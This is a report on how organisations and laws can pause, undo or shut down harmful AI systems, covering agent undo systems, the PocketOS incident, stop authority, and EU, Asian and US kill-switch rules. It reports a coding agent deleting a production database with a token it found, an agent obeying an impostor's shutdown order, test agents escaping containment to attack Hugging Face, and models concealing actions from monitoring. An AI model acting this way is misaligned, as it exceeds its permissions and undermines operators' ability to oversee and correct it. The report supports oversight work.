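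In the four workflows where a fault interrupted a change halfway, neither retrying nor using keys led to any recoveries. Checking the actual state before retrying raised the recovery rate to 26%, but all the successes came from one workflow, where the agent could see what was missing and had permission to add it.

### Undo systems for agents

Some designs avoid the need to undo an agent's actions by delaying their effects. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that makes the agent's file changes in a separate copy and holds its messages and other outside actions in an outbox. The system checks the task as a whole before releasing anything, which can reveal problems that no single step shows. For example, an agent might leak a password by reading a log that contains it, summarising the log and posting the summary to colleagues.

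In 45 risky test tasks, an ordinary agent carried out the harmful action every time. Cordon stopped all 45, while checks modelled on existing defences stopped 14 in time. Chen and colleagues built the tasks around the risks that Cordon addresses, so its perfect score is weak evidence of how it would handle other faults. When people approved the flagged actions, tasks took 23% longer on average, including the wait for approval.

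Cordon also discards failed work in about 4 milliseconds, and the agent could continue correctly afterwards in all 15 trials. Restoring the files with Git, the standard tool for tracking changes to code, succeeded in none of the 15, mostly because it leaves behind files it wasn't tracking. A more thorough Git clean-up succeeded in 12 but did not restore changed file permissions.

Taking snapshots now slows agents down very little. *Planarian* (2026) reports that taking one after every agent action added 1% to the running time of system administration tasks and less than 3% to that of software building tasks. Conventional full snapshots added 20% and 59%, respectively. An earlier design, in *Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing for AI Coding Agents* (2025), added 14.5%, or about 1.8 seconds per operation. The slowdown is therefore no longer a good reason to let an agent change files without a way to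 undo the changes. But restoring a snapshot cannot unsend a web request. If an agent has rented a server from a cloud company, restoring the agent's files does not end the rental, so the undo system has to send a cancellation.

A firm also has to decide how long to keep the old versions. *NaSh* (2025), a design for an AI-driven command line, aims to let users delay that decision for as long as possible, because people who leave the details to a model may notice a mistake only after many later operations.

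Other systems compensate for actions after a failure. According to *POLAR* (2026), which compares several designs, SagaLLM prepares compensating actions while planning a task and runs them in reverse if the task fails. STRATUS uses a separate undo agent, which keeps a list of the actions taken. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) also logs each action and looks up its compensation, but if it finds none, it treats the action as having no side effects. This default is dangerous because irreversible actions have no compensation. Waghmare and Sufi's software instead treats any unknown action as irreversible.

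Evidence suggests that agents can't be relied on to clean up after themselves, although that would be the simpler approach. *SecondChance* (Dokme, Avsian and Heck, 2026) collected 129 errors that agents had made during simulated tasks, then had 12 models continue from just after an error. A full recovery meant repairing the error, completing the task without damaging anything else and, in tasks with a user, telling the user about the error. The best model, GPT-6.1-sol, recovered fully in 16% of its runs without help and 27% with a repair plan. Across all the models, the rates were 2% and 5%. Telling the models that they had made an error, or even where it was, hardly helped most of them.

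Some of the errors could not be repaired, and Dokme and colleagues knew of no repair for many others. Even where they had shown that a repair existed, the best model completed only 54% of recoveries with a plan. Finishing the task did not reliably mean that the agent had repaired the error. In one set of tasks, 40 of the 84 successful runs left the original error in place, including a duplicate payment in some cases. Stronger models may do better, but for now the insurer should write its repair procedures in advance and have separate software check the result.

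Dokme and colleagues also looked for the moment when a repair became impossible. They could identify it exactly in nine cases, and each time it was when the mistaken action happened. Only a check or a delay before the action could have helped in those cases, however fast the response afterwards.

### How PocketOS got its data back

In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for rental businesses. The agent, which used Claude Opus 4.6 through the programming tool Cursor, was working on a routine task when it found an access token with broad permissions at Railway, the company's cloud provider. It used the token to delete the storage volume that held the database with a single command, which Railway's system did not ask it to confirm. The backups were on the same volume, so the command deleted them too, according to TechSpot's *AI coding agent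 running Claude wiped a startup's database*.

An AI coding agent deleted PocketOS's production database and backups in nine seconds, which led to a 30-hour outage, according to the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026). The newest usable backup was three months old. Staff restored it and began to rebuild the missing months from payment records, calendar entries and confirmation emails (Techlomedia, 2026). They could rebuild those months only because other services had kept their own records.

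Railway at first indicated that it could not recover the data. According to Tom's Hardware, it then recovered the data, apparently in full, and extended its policy of delaying deletions by 48 hours. The OECD's AI-generated summary still lists significant data loss. PocketOS had little control over the outcome because its recovery depended on what Railway could still find.

A company can make recovery much more reliable by storing backups in a separate account that the agent's credentials cannot reach. It should also restore a backup from time to time, since an untested one may be empty or three months old. A 48-hour delay before deletion becomes permanent is more than enough time to notice that a live database has disappeared, but it may be too short for a file that people open once a year.

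### What remains after an undo

Information is the hardest thing to take back, because deleting a message does not make its readers forget it. Sometimes the owner can make the information useless instead. If an agent publishes a password, the insurer can change it, but there is no similar remedy if the agent publishes a claimant's medical history.

If the agent pays the wrong person, who then spends the money or moves it abroad, the insurer may never get it back, but it can still pay the rightful claimant from its own funds. The insurer then bears the loss, so a firm that plans to rely on compensation also needs a spending limit for its agent.

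Later work can also spread a mistake long after someone has corrected the original entry. Suppose the agent records a 9,000-euro repair as 90,000 euros. That figure may raise the customer's next premium and the insurer's estimate of its future costs, and a colleague may use it to set prices for the whole street. Correcting the claim file changes none of these. To find them, the insurer needs a record, made as the work happens, of which entries depend on which others. Cordon keeps such a record for the duration of a task, but few systems have any form of undo. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of research on agents' memory, found some form of undo in only 27 of 435 works.

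If others have done a lot of work that relies on a wrong entry, restoring an old snapshot may do more damage than the error did. Accountants usually leave the wrong entry in the books and add another that corrects it, which preserves the later work and shows what happened. This works well for figures, but a wrong decision about a person also requires telling that person and giving them a way to challenge it.

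### Orders to delete a model

Regulators sometimes go beyond a rollback and order a firm to delete a model. In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, settled a case against Everalbum, the maker of a photo storage app. The FTC alleged that Everalbum had misled users about its use of face recognition and had kept the photos of people who had deactivated their accounts. The company had also used faces from customers' photos to develop face recognition technology. The settlement required it to delete the photos from deactivated accounts and also the models and algorithms it had developed with users' photos, which it could otherwise have continued to use.

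The FTC's case against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid concerned harm done by the system itself. For years, Rite Aid used face recognition in hundreds of shops to look for suspected shoplifters. According to the FTC, the system produced thousands of false matches, and staff followed, searched or publicly accused customers. Under a settlement announced in December 2023 and made final in 2024, Rite Aid may not use face recognition for security for five years. It also had to delete the images it had collected and any models or algorithms developed from them, and tell other firms that had received them to do the same.

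A deletion order prevents further use of the model and makes misusing data less profitable, but it doesn't compensate a customer whom staff searched because of a false match. Deletion can even make compensation harder, because the match records may be the only evidence of whom the system wrongly flagged. A regulator that wants those people to receive an apology or a payment should have the firm identify them before it deletes anything.

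## Who inside an organisation may stop a system, and who must

Knight Capital's staff had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect their servers from the market. To avoid this, a firm has to decide in advance who holds each of five things. The right to trigger a stop lets someone start a short hold or raise an alarm that others must answer. The power to order a stop lets someone halt the system even if colleagues object. The technical ability to carry out the order depends on passwords and knowledge of the software. The duty to stop makes someone answerable for failing to stop the system. The power to lift the stop lets someone allow the system to run again.

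At the insurer, the handler who noticed the wrong rejections had evidence but no right to stop the claims agent. The head of claims could have ordered a stop on Monday but had not heard about the fault. The engineers could cut the power at any time, but nobody expected them to read rejection letters. The insurer might divide the powers over the agent like this, with a name and telephone number for every role.

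| Power | Office hours | Nights and weekends |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger a 30-minute hold on rejections and letters | Anyone who works on claims, including switchboard staff | The handler on duty or the mailing contractor's shift supervisor |
| Order a pause of the whole agent | The head of claims, or the deputy head | The executive on call, or a second executive after 15 minutes without an answer |
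| Carry out the pause at the insurer | The operations engineer | The engineer on call, or a second engineer |
| Block the insurer's account at the provider | The provider's support desk, if someone on an agreed list asks | The provider's emergency line, on the same terms |
| Duty to decide | The head of claims | The executive on call |
| Lift the pause | The chief risk officer | The chief risk officer's deputy, for urgent reasons only |

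A deputy needs their own login. If the second executive has to wake the first to get a password, the insurer effectively has only one person on call. If each executive answers within 15 minutes 90% of the time, having two raises the chance of an answer to 99%, assuming their absences are unrelated. They would be related if, for example, both executives were on the same flight.

Only one person at a time has the duty to stop the system, because two people who share it can each assume that the other is dealing with the problem. The chief risk officer, rather than the head of claims, decides when to lift the pause, because the head of claims has a growing backlog and therefore an incentive to believe that the fault is fixed.

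### Letting everyone halt the system briefly

Any worker on a Toyota production line who suspects a threat to quality or safety can pull the andon cable, which automatically stops production while staff deal with the problem. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) adapts the idea to a hypothetical US government project to build AI that matches or exceeds people in all cognitive areas. Any member of the technical staff, however junior, could halt a training run. A single point of contact would carry out the order, so the staff member wouldn't have to collect permissions first.

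Longer pauses would need approval from more senior people. The person who called the halt might have an hour to justify it to the compliance and risk teams. If the threat seemed credible, the matter would reach the board and a designated government official within several more hours. The board would make the final decision on whether to extend the pause or end it.

Some rough figures for the insurer show why the right should be broad and the halt short. Suppose 40 handlers work on claims, and each has a 5% chance per day of recognising a fault and acting on it. If all of them may halt the system, the chance that at least one does so on the first day is about 87%. If only two people may, it is about 10%. (The true advantage is probably smaller, because people who see colleagues carry on tend to carry on too.)

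If each handler also halts the system by mistake once every two years, there will be 20 mistaken halts a year. A half-hour pause costs 500 euros by the earlier estimate, so 20 of them would cost 10,000 euros. If each were a full stop costing 20,000 euros, the total would be 400,000 euros, as much as the harm from a faulty batch.

Giving many people the right to stop a system also creates a risk of sabotage. Hastings-Woodhouse considers an alternative in which staff request a pause and the compliance or risk team must review the request quickly. This might be too slow if a dangerous system could get out of control suddenly, and experts disagree about how suddenly that could happen. Hastings-Woodhouse therefore regards letting all staff pause a system immediately as the most cautious policy, with senior approval required after the first hour to limit abuse.

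Railways have long tolerated some abuse of emergency alarms. Perez notes that the British train operator Greater Anglia recorded 219 malicious uses in 2018, which caused more than 4,100 minutes of delay, or about 19 minutes each. The authorities fine people who misuse the alarms, but passengers still have access to them. An employer can identify abusers more easily than a railway can, because a console with individual logins records who pressed the button.

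### Letting anyone recommend a shutdown and an operator order it

A right to halt a refinery immediately would be dangerous, because an abrupt stop can cause the release that people are trying to prevent. California adopted a rule for petroleum refineries after a 2012 fire at Chevron's refinery in Richmond. Since October 2017, the rule has required employers to guarantee any employee the authority to recommend a partial or complete shutdown because of a process safety hazard, and to guarantee the qualified operator in charge of the unit the authority to order one.

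Perez contrasts this with federal law, which assigns emergency shutdowns to qualified operators. Other employees have only the right to refuse work that they reasonably believe would cause death or serious injury, a right the Supreme Court recognised in *Whirlpool Corp. v. Marshall* (1980). Refusing work protects the person who refuses but does not shut down the plant, just as a claims handler who refused to use the insurer's system would not stop it from sending letters.

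The Californian refinery rule suits AI systems whose sudden halt could hurt people, such as one that adjusts the flow of electricity through a grid. But it relies on the operator's judgement, and experience can mislead operators. In 2014, high-pressure alarms went off in the control room of DuPont's plant in La Porte, Texas. Staff attributed them to a familiar problem with condensate in the pipes, but the cause was methyl mercaptan, a toxic chemical whose release killed four workers. A firm that copies the rule should therefore set a deadline for answering a recommendation and record the reasons for any refusal. Otherwise the operator can dismiss a warning as the usual problem without anyone else looking at it.

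Warnings can travel upwards quickly. In 1959 the US government set up CRITIC, a system for urgent intelligence warnings. According to Hastings-Woodhouse, in its first year it cut the time that critical intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. In the version described in 1979, any government official could write a warning, but only the National Security Agency could transmit it. An automated system then delivered it to every recipient at once.

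### Giving the power to someone outside the product team

Broad rights to halt a system or make recommendations do not settle who makes the final decision. In *The Real Question to Ask About AI Governance*, published in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, Adobe's head of AI and data governance argues that most companies give that decision to the wrong person. Ethics officers and governance councils can warn and recommend, but the decision usually belongs to someone whose main job is to ship products and meet revenue targets.

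At Adobe, each AI system has a named owner, and a central steering committee can take up disputed cases. The committee reports to the trust and security organisation instead of the product team, so its members can refuse without answering to the people who gain from going ahead.

The earlier rule, to stop when the probability of a fault p exceeds C/H, shows how much incentives can matter. If the person deciding feels only a share a of the harm and a share b of the cost, that person will stop when

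p > (b/a) × (C/H).

At the insurer, the loss from a stop is 5% of the harm from leaving a fault running (C/H), so the system should be stopped once a fault is more than 5% likely. A product manager who answers for all the lost revenue but only a tenth of the harm to claimants will wait until a fault is 50% likely. A safety officer with the opposite incentives will stop the system at 0.5%, which is too early. Making the officer independent removes the manager's bias but can introduce the opposite one, so the officer should also have to account for the harm that stops cause.

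In the Adobe article, an executive describes their own programme and gives no figures on how often the committee has stopped anything. A committee also learns of problems later than the people using the system, and it may take days to meet. The insurer's table therefore combines all three arrangements. Anyone working on claims can start a short hold, a manager who knows the process can extend it to a full pause, and someone outside the claims department decides when it ends.

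### Whether people use the authority they have

Many construction and manufacturing employers have stop-work authority programmes, which entitle workers to raise safety concerns and refuse hazardous work without retaliation. Good figures on how often workers use this authority are hard to find. The clearest related evidence is from aviation, where pilots have both the power and the duty to abandon a landing if the approach is unstable, but do so in only about 3% of such cases.

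Hastings-Woodhouse reports that communication failures, particularly from junior to senior staff, often cause accidents, which is why airlines train junior crew members to be assertive. Several US government agencies have formal channels for dissent, but fear of retaliation has often deterred staff from using them. Retaliation has occasionally happened even though most of these agencies prohibit it.

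The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has a better process, in which a panel of three reviews the objection. Ideally, the panel members have relevant expertise and come from outside the objector's chain of command. A surrogate can present the case so that the objector remains anonymous, and the objector can appeal. Anonymity is harder at the insurer because the login record identifies whoever halts the system. The insurer could let only the chief risk officer see that record and forbid managers to use it in appraisals.

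*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) recommends a similar compromise for major decisions about AI. An outside supervisor would read the full record, including the names of people who objected. The public would see who made the decision and whether anyone challenged it, but not the challengers' names. It also recommends choosing challengers whose pay and promotion don't depend on the decision going through.

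Production pressure can discourage people from stopping a system even when nobody threatens them. A handler who halts the claims system leaves colleagues with a longer queue and may miss a weekly target that wasn't adjusted for the halt. The insurer can at least adjust the target. OpenAI released the sycophantic GPT-4o update despite its testers' doubts. People who see such doubts overruled a few times may reasonably conclude that objecting is a waste of effort.

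Silence after an alarm can have the same effect. In 2013 smoke filled a carriage of a London Underground train at Holland Park station, and passengers pulled the alarm. It worked, but nobody told them so. They saw little or no response and couldn't open the doors, so about thirteen climbed out onto the track. At the insurer, whoever triggers a hold should quickly hear that someone is looking into it, and later what that person found.

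Staff also have to know that they have the right to stop a system. Washington's transit authority at first did not publicise its escalator stop buttons because it feared pranks. It ordered prominent signs only after an escalator caught a rider's clothing and strangled the rider, according to Perez.

Even confident, well-protected staff may not recognise what they see. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that OpenAI's engineers noticed some unauthorised network traffic in May 2026 but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July. A rule that allowed a halt only for proven danger would not have helped them, but one that allowed a brief, minimally disruptive hold for anything unexplained might have.

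### What AI companies have published

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's policy on severe risks, divides authority over new models among three groups. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends which safeguards a model needs, the company's leadership can approve or reject the recommendations, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees those decisions. The advisory group cannot overrule the executives who want to release the product, so it resembles the councils that Adobe's head of governance criticises.

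In 2024 OpenAI made its safety committee an independent committee of the board, with authority to delay model launches over safety concerns (Peters, in *OpenAI is launching an ‘independent’ safety board*).

According to Longterm Wiki, an online reference work, the committee has been part of the OpenAI Foundation since October 2025, is chaired by Zico Kolter, and has authority to halt model releases. The wiki's own source check found that the announcement it cites confirms that the committee oversees safety practices but does not explicitly mention a power to halt releases.

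Blocking a release is different from stopping a model that people are already using. Perez examined the main developers' published frameworks and found that none provides for halting a model already running. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (July 2026 version) commits the company to delaying development and deployment in some circumstances. Under Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (April 2026 version), the company responds to unacceptable risk by withholding a model before deployment. OpenAI's framework commits the company to halting further development of a model that reaches a "Critical" level of capability until the company has specified adequate safeguards.

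OpenAI described Control Room, its central system for halting research workloads, about five weeks after Perez's survey of 4 October 2026. 凤凰网 reports that OpenAI's monitoring models can either raise an alert or pause a job themselves, depending on the risk. With this system and its separate arrangements for public models, OpenAI can do more than Perez's finding about written frameworks suggests.

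It is less clear who at OpenAI must give the order. In August, OpenAI described a rule that teams must pause unless a serious alarm proves false within 30 minutes, but this rule concerns research and assigns the duty to teams rather than a named person. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* goes further, arguing that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. This would put the burden on whoever wants to continue, though again only in training. Perez's comparison does not include OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers models subject to the EU's AI Act.

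Developers can stop a running model without a written framework, as Anthropic did in June 2026 and OpenAI did with the GPT-4o update. But outsiders cannot tell who may order such a stop when no government has demanded it, or how often it happens. Perez notes that Anthropic did not disclose until August 2026 that it had rolled back some of a model's training in February and frozen some training environments in April.

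Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its models on 14 September 2026 and invited comments for six weeks. Under the draft, models must never resist correction or shutdown, expand their scope without authorisation, adopt goals that nobody gave them, or hide their reasoning from human auditors. Rosenbacke and colleagues approve of the shutdown rule but point out that it leaves open who holds the switch and who decides to use it. Microsoft's 2022 Responsible AI Standard deals more directly with people, requiring developers to make sure that those responsible for oversight can understand when and how to interrupt a system. Perez objects that this requirement assumes a way to interrupt the system exists but doesn't require anyone to build one.

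### Checking who gives the order

The more people are allowed to stop a system, the more important it is to check that an order to stop comes from one of them. The agent that shut itself down for a stranger had identified its owner mainly by display name and conversational tone, according to the study that Perez cites. Many services let users choose their own display names, so copying one takes seconds.

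The stranger's order to shut down might only have delayed the owner if it had come alone, but deleting the files destroyed work, and transferring the administrator rights gave the stranger control. A stop order should therefore only hold the system where it is. An impostor who gets past the checks can then cause a delay, but cannot steal or destroy anything.

The insurer can match its checks to the damage a false order could do. An ordinary staff login is enough for a half-hour hold. Pausing the whole agent might also require a code from the manager's phone. Lifting a pause, deleting data or changing who is authorised should require two people, because an impostor could do lasting harm and a few minutes' delay rarely matters.

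For orders sent between programs, a digital signature is much safer than a name. The sender's software uses a secret key to produce a code for each message, and the receiving software can check the code without having the key. The signed order should identify the system and the action, so that nobody can turn permission to hold letters into permission to delete files. It should also contain the time and a unique number. Otherwise, an attacker who had copied a genuine stop order could send it again a week later.

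People have to authenticate each other too. If the insurer's executive rings the provider's emergency line at three in the morning, whoever answers cannot rely on a familiar voice as proof of identity. They can confirm who is calling by ringing back on a number agreed in advance, which takes about a minute. Meanwhile, the provider can slow the agent down, which does little damage if the call turns out to be a hoax.

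Hastings-Woodhouse adds that, for very capable models, the point of contact who carries out pauses should not interact with the model while on duty, in case it has learned to manipulate people. In the proposed project, even the US president would have to go through this person, because the data centre would have no outside connection for a remote switch.

Strict checks can also lock out people who are allowed to stop the agent. If the login service fails, or the agent has changed the passwords, nobody at the insurer can use the console. The insurer should have a way to stop the agent without logging in, such as a physical switch in a staffed room, with an alarm that sounds when someone uses it.

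### Blame without control

Madeleine Clare Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) describes people who take the blame when an automated system fails, although they had little control over it. The title refers to the front of a car, which crumples in a crash to protect the people inside, whereas a moral crumple zone protects the technology at a person's expense. Elish and Tim Hwang had earlier called such a person a "liability sponge".

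A list of named people could easily produce this result. The executive on call might receive a one-line alert at night and have 15 minutes to respond, without being able to see the agent's decisions. If the executive let the agent run and claimants suffered, the insurer could blame the executive, while the people who designed the alert kept their bonuses. Perez cites Ben Green's study of 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms. Green concluded that such policies make the use of algorithms seem legitimate by relying on checks that people cannot perform.

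Rosenbacke and colleagues still want a named person responsible for every consequential decision, because committees can otherwise leave no one responsible. To prevent scapegoating, they would record who supplied the evidence, who objected, who decided, whether anyone could still stop or undo the decision, and what happened afterwards. After a serious failure, reviewers would judge the decision by what people knew at the time and also examine the institution's part. A reasonable decision that turned out badly would be defensible, but ignoring a warning without a written reason would not. Judging people by results alone can make them behave worse. For example, a surgeon can keep a low death rate by refusing the sickest patients.

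This is a good reply if the record is accurate and the reviewers are independent. A firm that investigates itself has an incentive to blame the executive on call for not acting. Even an accurate record doesn't make up for the executive's lack of control. The insurer should therefore require someone to stop a system only if that person has the power to order the stop, the evidence to judge whether it is needed and enough time to decide.

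If the organisation can't meet those conditions at night, as may happen, it should have the software pause the agent automatically, and the executive should only have to answer the alert. The senior managers who approved the threshold for pausing would be responsible for it, since they did so during office hours and had time to examine the evidence.

### Whether a stop button weakens everyday responsibility

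In *AI kill switch no silver bullet*, Popovski raises a different objection on behalf of the Governance Institute of Australia, that a "big red button" mentality undermines accountability because organisations should concentrate on preventing agents from acting badly. Popovski argues that boards and executives should approve a statement of authority for each agent that specifies which decisions the agent may make, its operating limits, when it must escalate a case and which matters it must leave to people. Popovski accepts a kill switch only as a last resort.

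The objection is plausible, but Popovski offers no evidence that having a stop mechanism makes organisations careless. A manager who expects somebody else to press a button may be less careful about what the agent can access, and a deployer may assume that safety is the provider's job. But narrow permissions cannot halt an agent that is misusing the permissions it has. The insurer's model was authorised to reject claims, and it caused harm by rejecting the wrong ones.

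Treating every stop as a last resort would also discourage brief holds, which disrupt the least. It makes sense to reserve a full shutdown for serious cases, but a handler who has to exhaust every alternative before holding a batch of letters will usually act too late. The statement of authority that Popovski recommends could instead list the people who may hold or pause the agent alongside the decisions the agent may make. Whoever approves the agent's powers would then have to consider at the same time how to withdraw them.

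Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest checking whether everyday responsibility is working by counting how many decisions changed after someone challenged them, before anyone needed to stop the system. At the insurer, the count would include a new policy wording that the claims department sent back for testing because a handler said the clause on water damage was unclear.

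## What the law requires, and who outside the firm can order a stop

Everyone in the insurer's table of powers works for the insurer or one of its suppliers. If none of them stops the system, only a regulator, a court or another firm that controls something the system needs can. Perez used the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms, to measure how often anyone stops a harmful system.

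Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, independently classified 1,400 incidents. Perez excluded those in which AI played only an incidental part, leaving 1,213. In 972 of these (80%), nobody and nothing stopped the system. Withdrawing a system after the harm was complete did not count as a stop. In 2016, for example, a security robot at a shopping mall in Silicon Valley ran into a small child and then resumed its patrol. The mall took its robots out of service within days, but the study records no stop.

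Of the other 241 incidents, companies chose to stop the system themselves in 76, agencies or governments ordered a stop in 58, courts ordered one in 41, and platforms or cloud providers cut the system off in 34. Built-in technical cut-offs, the nearest thing to a red button, stopped the system in only 32. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay within a day when it began to produce racist posts, and a Brazilian court halted face recognition in the São Paulo metro.

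Perez also asked what could have stopped the 972 systems that kept going. In 340 cases, somebody had a usable way to stop the system and did not use it. In the other 632, a way to stop it could have existed but did not. Nobody had the authority to stop the system in 506 of these cases, and the technology to do so was missing in 126. For example, courts in the United States used the COMPAS program for years to predict reoffending, although researchers had documented its racial skew, and no institution was responsible for suspending it.

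The pattern reversed for agentic systems, where authority was missing in 5 cases and technology was missing in 30. But 23 of those 30 cases involved vehicles or robots and only 6 involved software agents, so the reversal is weak evidence about an agent like the insurer's.

The database contains only reported incidents, and a harm that somebody stopped early seldom makes the news, so the true share of harmful systems that nobody stops is probably below 80%. The split between gaps in authority and gaps in technology is even less certain. The two models agreed on whether a stop was feasible in only 60% of incidents, and Perez had instructed them to count most harms from AI-generated content, such as deepfakes, as gaps in the law. Both models cited that instruction in 249 of the 506 cases. If all 249 counted as technical gaps instead, the share lacking authority would fall from 80% to about 41%.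 That is an extreme assumption, and in Perez's own check, which reclassifies fewer cases, the share is no lower than 68%. The count of actual stops does not depend on the instruction, and it better supports the view that institutions stop more systems than switches do.

### What forty laws and codes require

Few laws give those institutions a clear power to act. Perez examined forty laws, standards and company policies on AI and found binding stop requirements in seven. Only three of the seven apply to systems in operation: the EU's AI Act, Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence and Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization.

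The other four cover a service or one customer's use of it. Under California's AI Transparency Act, for example, a provider must revoke a customer's licence within 96 hours of discovering that the customer has altered the licensed system so that it can no longer mark its output as AI-generated. The system keeps running for everyone else.

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, whose current version takes effect in January 2027, require developers to report dangerous incidents but don't give the authorities who receive the reports any power to interrupt the model. Both laws cover incidents in which a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls. If people are at imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

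None of the forty covers the servers, processors or power supply an agent depends on. A regulator who wanted to order a cloud company to shut down the insurer's agent would need authority from some other law.

### The EU AI Act's chain of duties

The AI Act reserves its strictest duties for high-risk systems, including many used in hiring, education and credit. The insurer's household claims system probably wouldn't count as high-risk, because the Act lists risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance but not household claims. If the insurer also sold health insurance and bought an AI system to set the premiums, the following duties and powers would apply.

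| Article | Who acts | What the Act provides |
|---|---|---|
| 14(4)(e) | The provider | Must build the system so that an overseer can interrupt it with a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings it to a safe state |
| 26(2) | The deployer | Must assign overseers who have the necessary competence, training and authority |
| 26(5) | The deployer | Must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authority if it has reason to consider that normal use may present a risk |
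| 20 | The provider | Must correct, withdraw, disable or recall a system that it has reason to consider in breach of the Act |
| 79, 82 and 83 | The national authority | May require correction, withdrawal or recall |
| 93(1)(c) | The European Commission | May require the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict its availability, withdraw it or recall it |

Article 26(2) comes close to the rule that nobody should have the duty to stop a system without the authority to do so. The Act's preamble adds that the system should have built-in constraints it cannot override, but the Act never defines a safe state.

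The duty to suspend depends on the insurer's own judgement. The duty applies to risks that remain even when the insurer follows the provider's instructions. Because the insurer cannot inspect the model for these risks, it would have to rely on complaints, its own records and whatever the provider chose to explain.

The duties can also move to a firm that is less able to carry them out. If the insurer sells the system under its own name or modifies it substantially, the Act treats the insurer as the provider. The original developer must still give the insurer information and reasonable technical access, but mainly to help it show that the system complies with the Act. That duty does not require the developer to help with an urgent stop.

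Public authorities cannot order anyone to press the built-in button, but they can stop a running system indirectly by ordering a recall, which the Act defines to include disabling a system already in use. The authority has to evaluate the system before it orders a recall, and may then give the firm up to 15 working days to comply. A system that decides 600 cases a day would decide 9,000 in that time. The authority can set a shorter deadline, but the procedure includes nothing like an emergency stop.

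Perez also objects that the Act mostly specifies who must tell whom. The deployer must inform the provider and the authority, and the provider must inform its distributors and other customers, but nobody has to confirm that the system has stopped.

For general-purpose models, a provider that ignores the Commission's demand faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. The Act's voluntary code of practice commits signatories to restrict, withdraw or recall a model if its risks are unacceptable, but each signatory judges the risks of its own model.

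Most of the duties in this chain don't bind anyone yet. The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment known as the AI Omnibus entered into force six days earlier and postponed them, as National Law Review reports. For stand-alone systems, including the one that sets health premiums, they now start on 2 December 2027. For AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, they start on 2 August 2028, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation* places the new dates in Chapter III of the Act, which contains Articles 14, 20 and 26.

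SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* notes that the Act's general starting date remained 2 August 2026, so the public powers in the table have applied since then, although authorities have fewer rules to enforce. In December 2026 an authority can act against a dangerous system, but the Act does not yet require the insurer to suspend it or the provider to fit a stop button.

### Vietnam and Korea

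Vietnam's law took effect on 1 March 2026, and Perez considers its division of responsibilities the most complete of any national law in the survey. When a serious incident occurs, Article 12 requires developers and providers to fix, suspend or recall the system promptly and notify the authorities. Deployers and users must record and report the incident and help resolve it. The responsible state agency can require a suspension or recall when necessary, whether or not the firm has failed to act.

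The weakness of Article 12 of Vietnam's law is that it applies only after a serious incident. A separate transitional rule gives systems that were already running when the law took effect 12 months to comply, or 18 in healthcare, education and finance. During that period the authority can suspend them if it finds a risk of serious harm, so it can act earlier against an old system than Article 12 allows against a new one.

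Under Korea's Article 60, the head of any central government agency can ask a firm to activate an "emergency shutdown" when necessary to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies. The firm must comply unless it has good cause not to. Wrongly rejected insurance claims would not normally qualify, however much money they cost people.

But Korean law doesn't require anyone to build a shutdown mechanism. The science and technology minister can only recommend one, and a firm that has none might argue that it has good cause for not complying with a call to shut down. Since every agency head can make that call, no single agency has to prepare to use the power, and Perez doubts that it could work in an emergency. Korea's newer AI law, in force since January 2026, lets the minister order a firm to end a violation, but only after an investigation. The EU will require a shutdown mechanism, but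 officials cannot use it.

### The American proposals

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the US House of Representatives, would require a kill switch and let the government order its use. Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) announced it on 23 July as a measure for the most powerful systems. The bill would cover AI systems developed with more than $100 million worth of computing power, if the company offering them to others earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year. It would not cover the insurer but might cover the firm that supplies the insurer's model.

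A covered company would have to be able to stop the model from producing output, cut off users' access, suspend a particular account or pattern of use, and shut the system down. After a "covered incident", the Secretary of Homeland Security could order the company to take proportionate action. These incidents include interference with a lawful shutdown instruction, a model concealing its actions from monitoring, a loss of control, and unintended behaviour that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million of damage.

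The bill also covers several steps that the EU's chain omits. A company that receives an order must preserve the model and its operating records, notify users where practicable and confirm that it has carried out the order. The government must then verify this, for example by an inspection.

A company that defied an order could be fined up to $20 million a day. A company at the $500 million threshold, which earns about $1.4 million a day from the technology, could not afford that for long. A company earning $50 billion a year, or about $137 million a day, might find it cheaper to pay the fine than to stop, so the government's right to also go to court could matter more.

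The bill's main weakness is its trigger. The Secretary can give an order only after an incident has occurred, whereas the Korean power covers imminent harm. The definition of an incident also excludes anything that happens during structured testing. Lawmakers cited the OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face in support of the bill, according to TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026), but those agents were taking part in a test. The government could argue that the exclusion ended when they escaped the controlled environment, but it would be better to settle that question before an emergency. The bill's text is dated 13 July, eight days before OpenAI disclosed the attack.

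Senator John Kennedy proposed an AI Emergency Button Act, which would require companies to build an emergency shutdown for superintelligent models. In mid-September he asked the Senate to pass it by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block. Rand Paul objected, so the Senate never voted on the bill's merits. He argued that Congress could kill innovation if it acted before it understood the technology (Anadolu Ajansı, *ABD Senatosunda "yapay zeka acil kapatma tuşu" yasa tasarısının oylanması talebi engellendi*, 2026, in Turkish).

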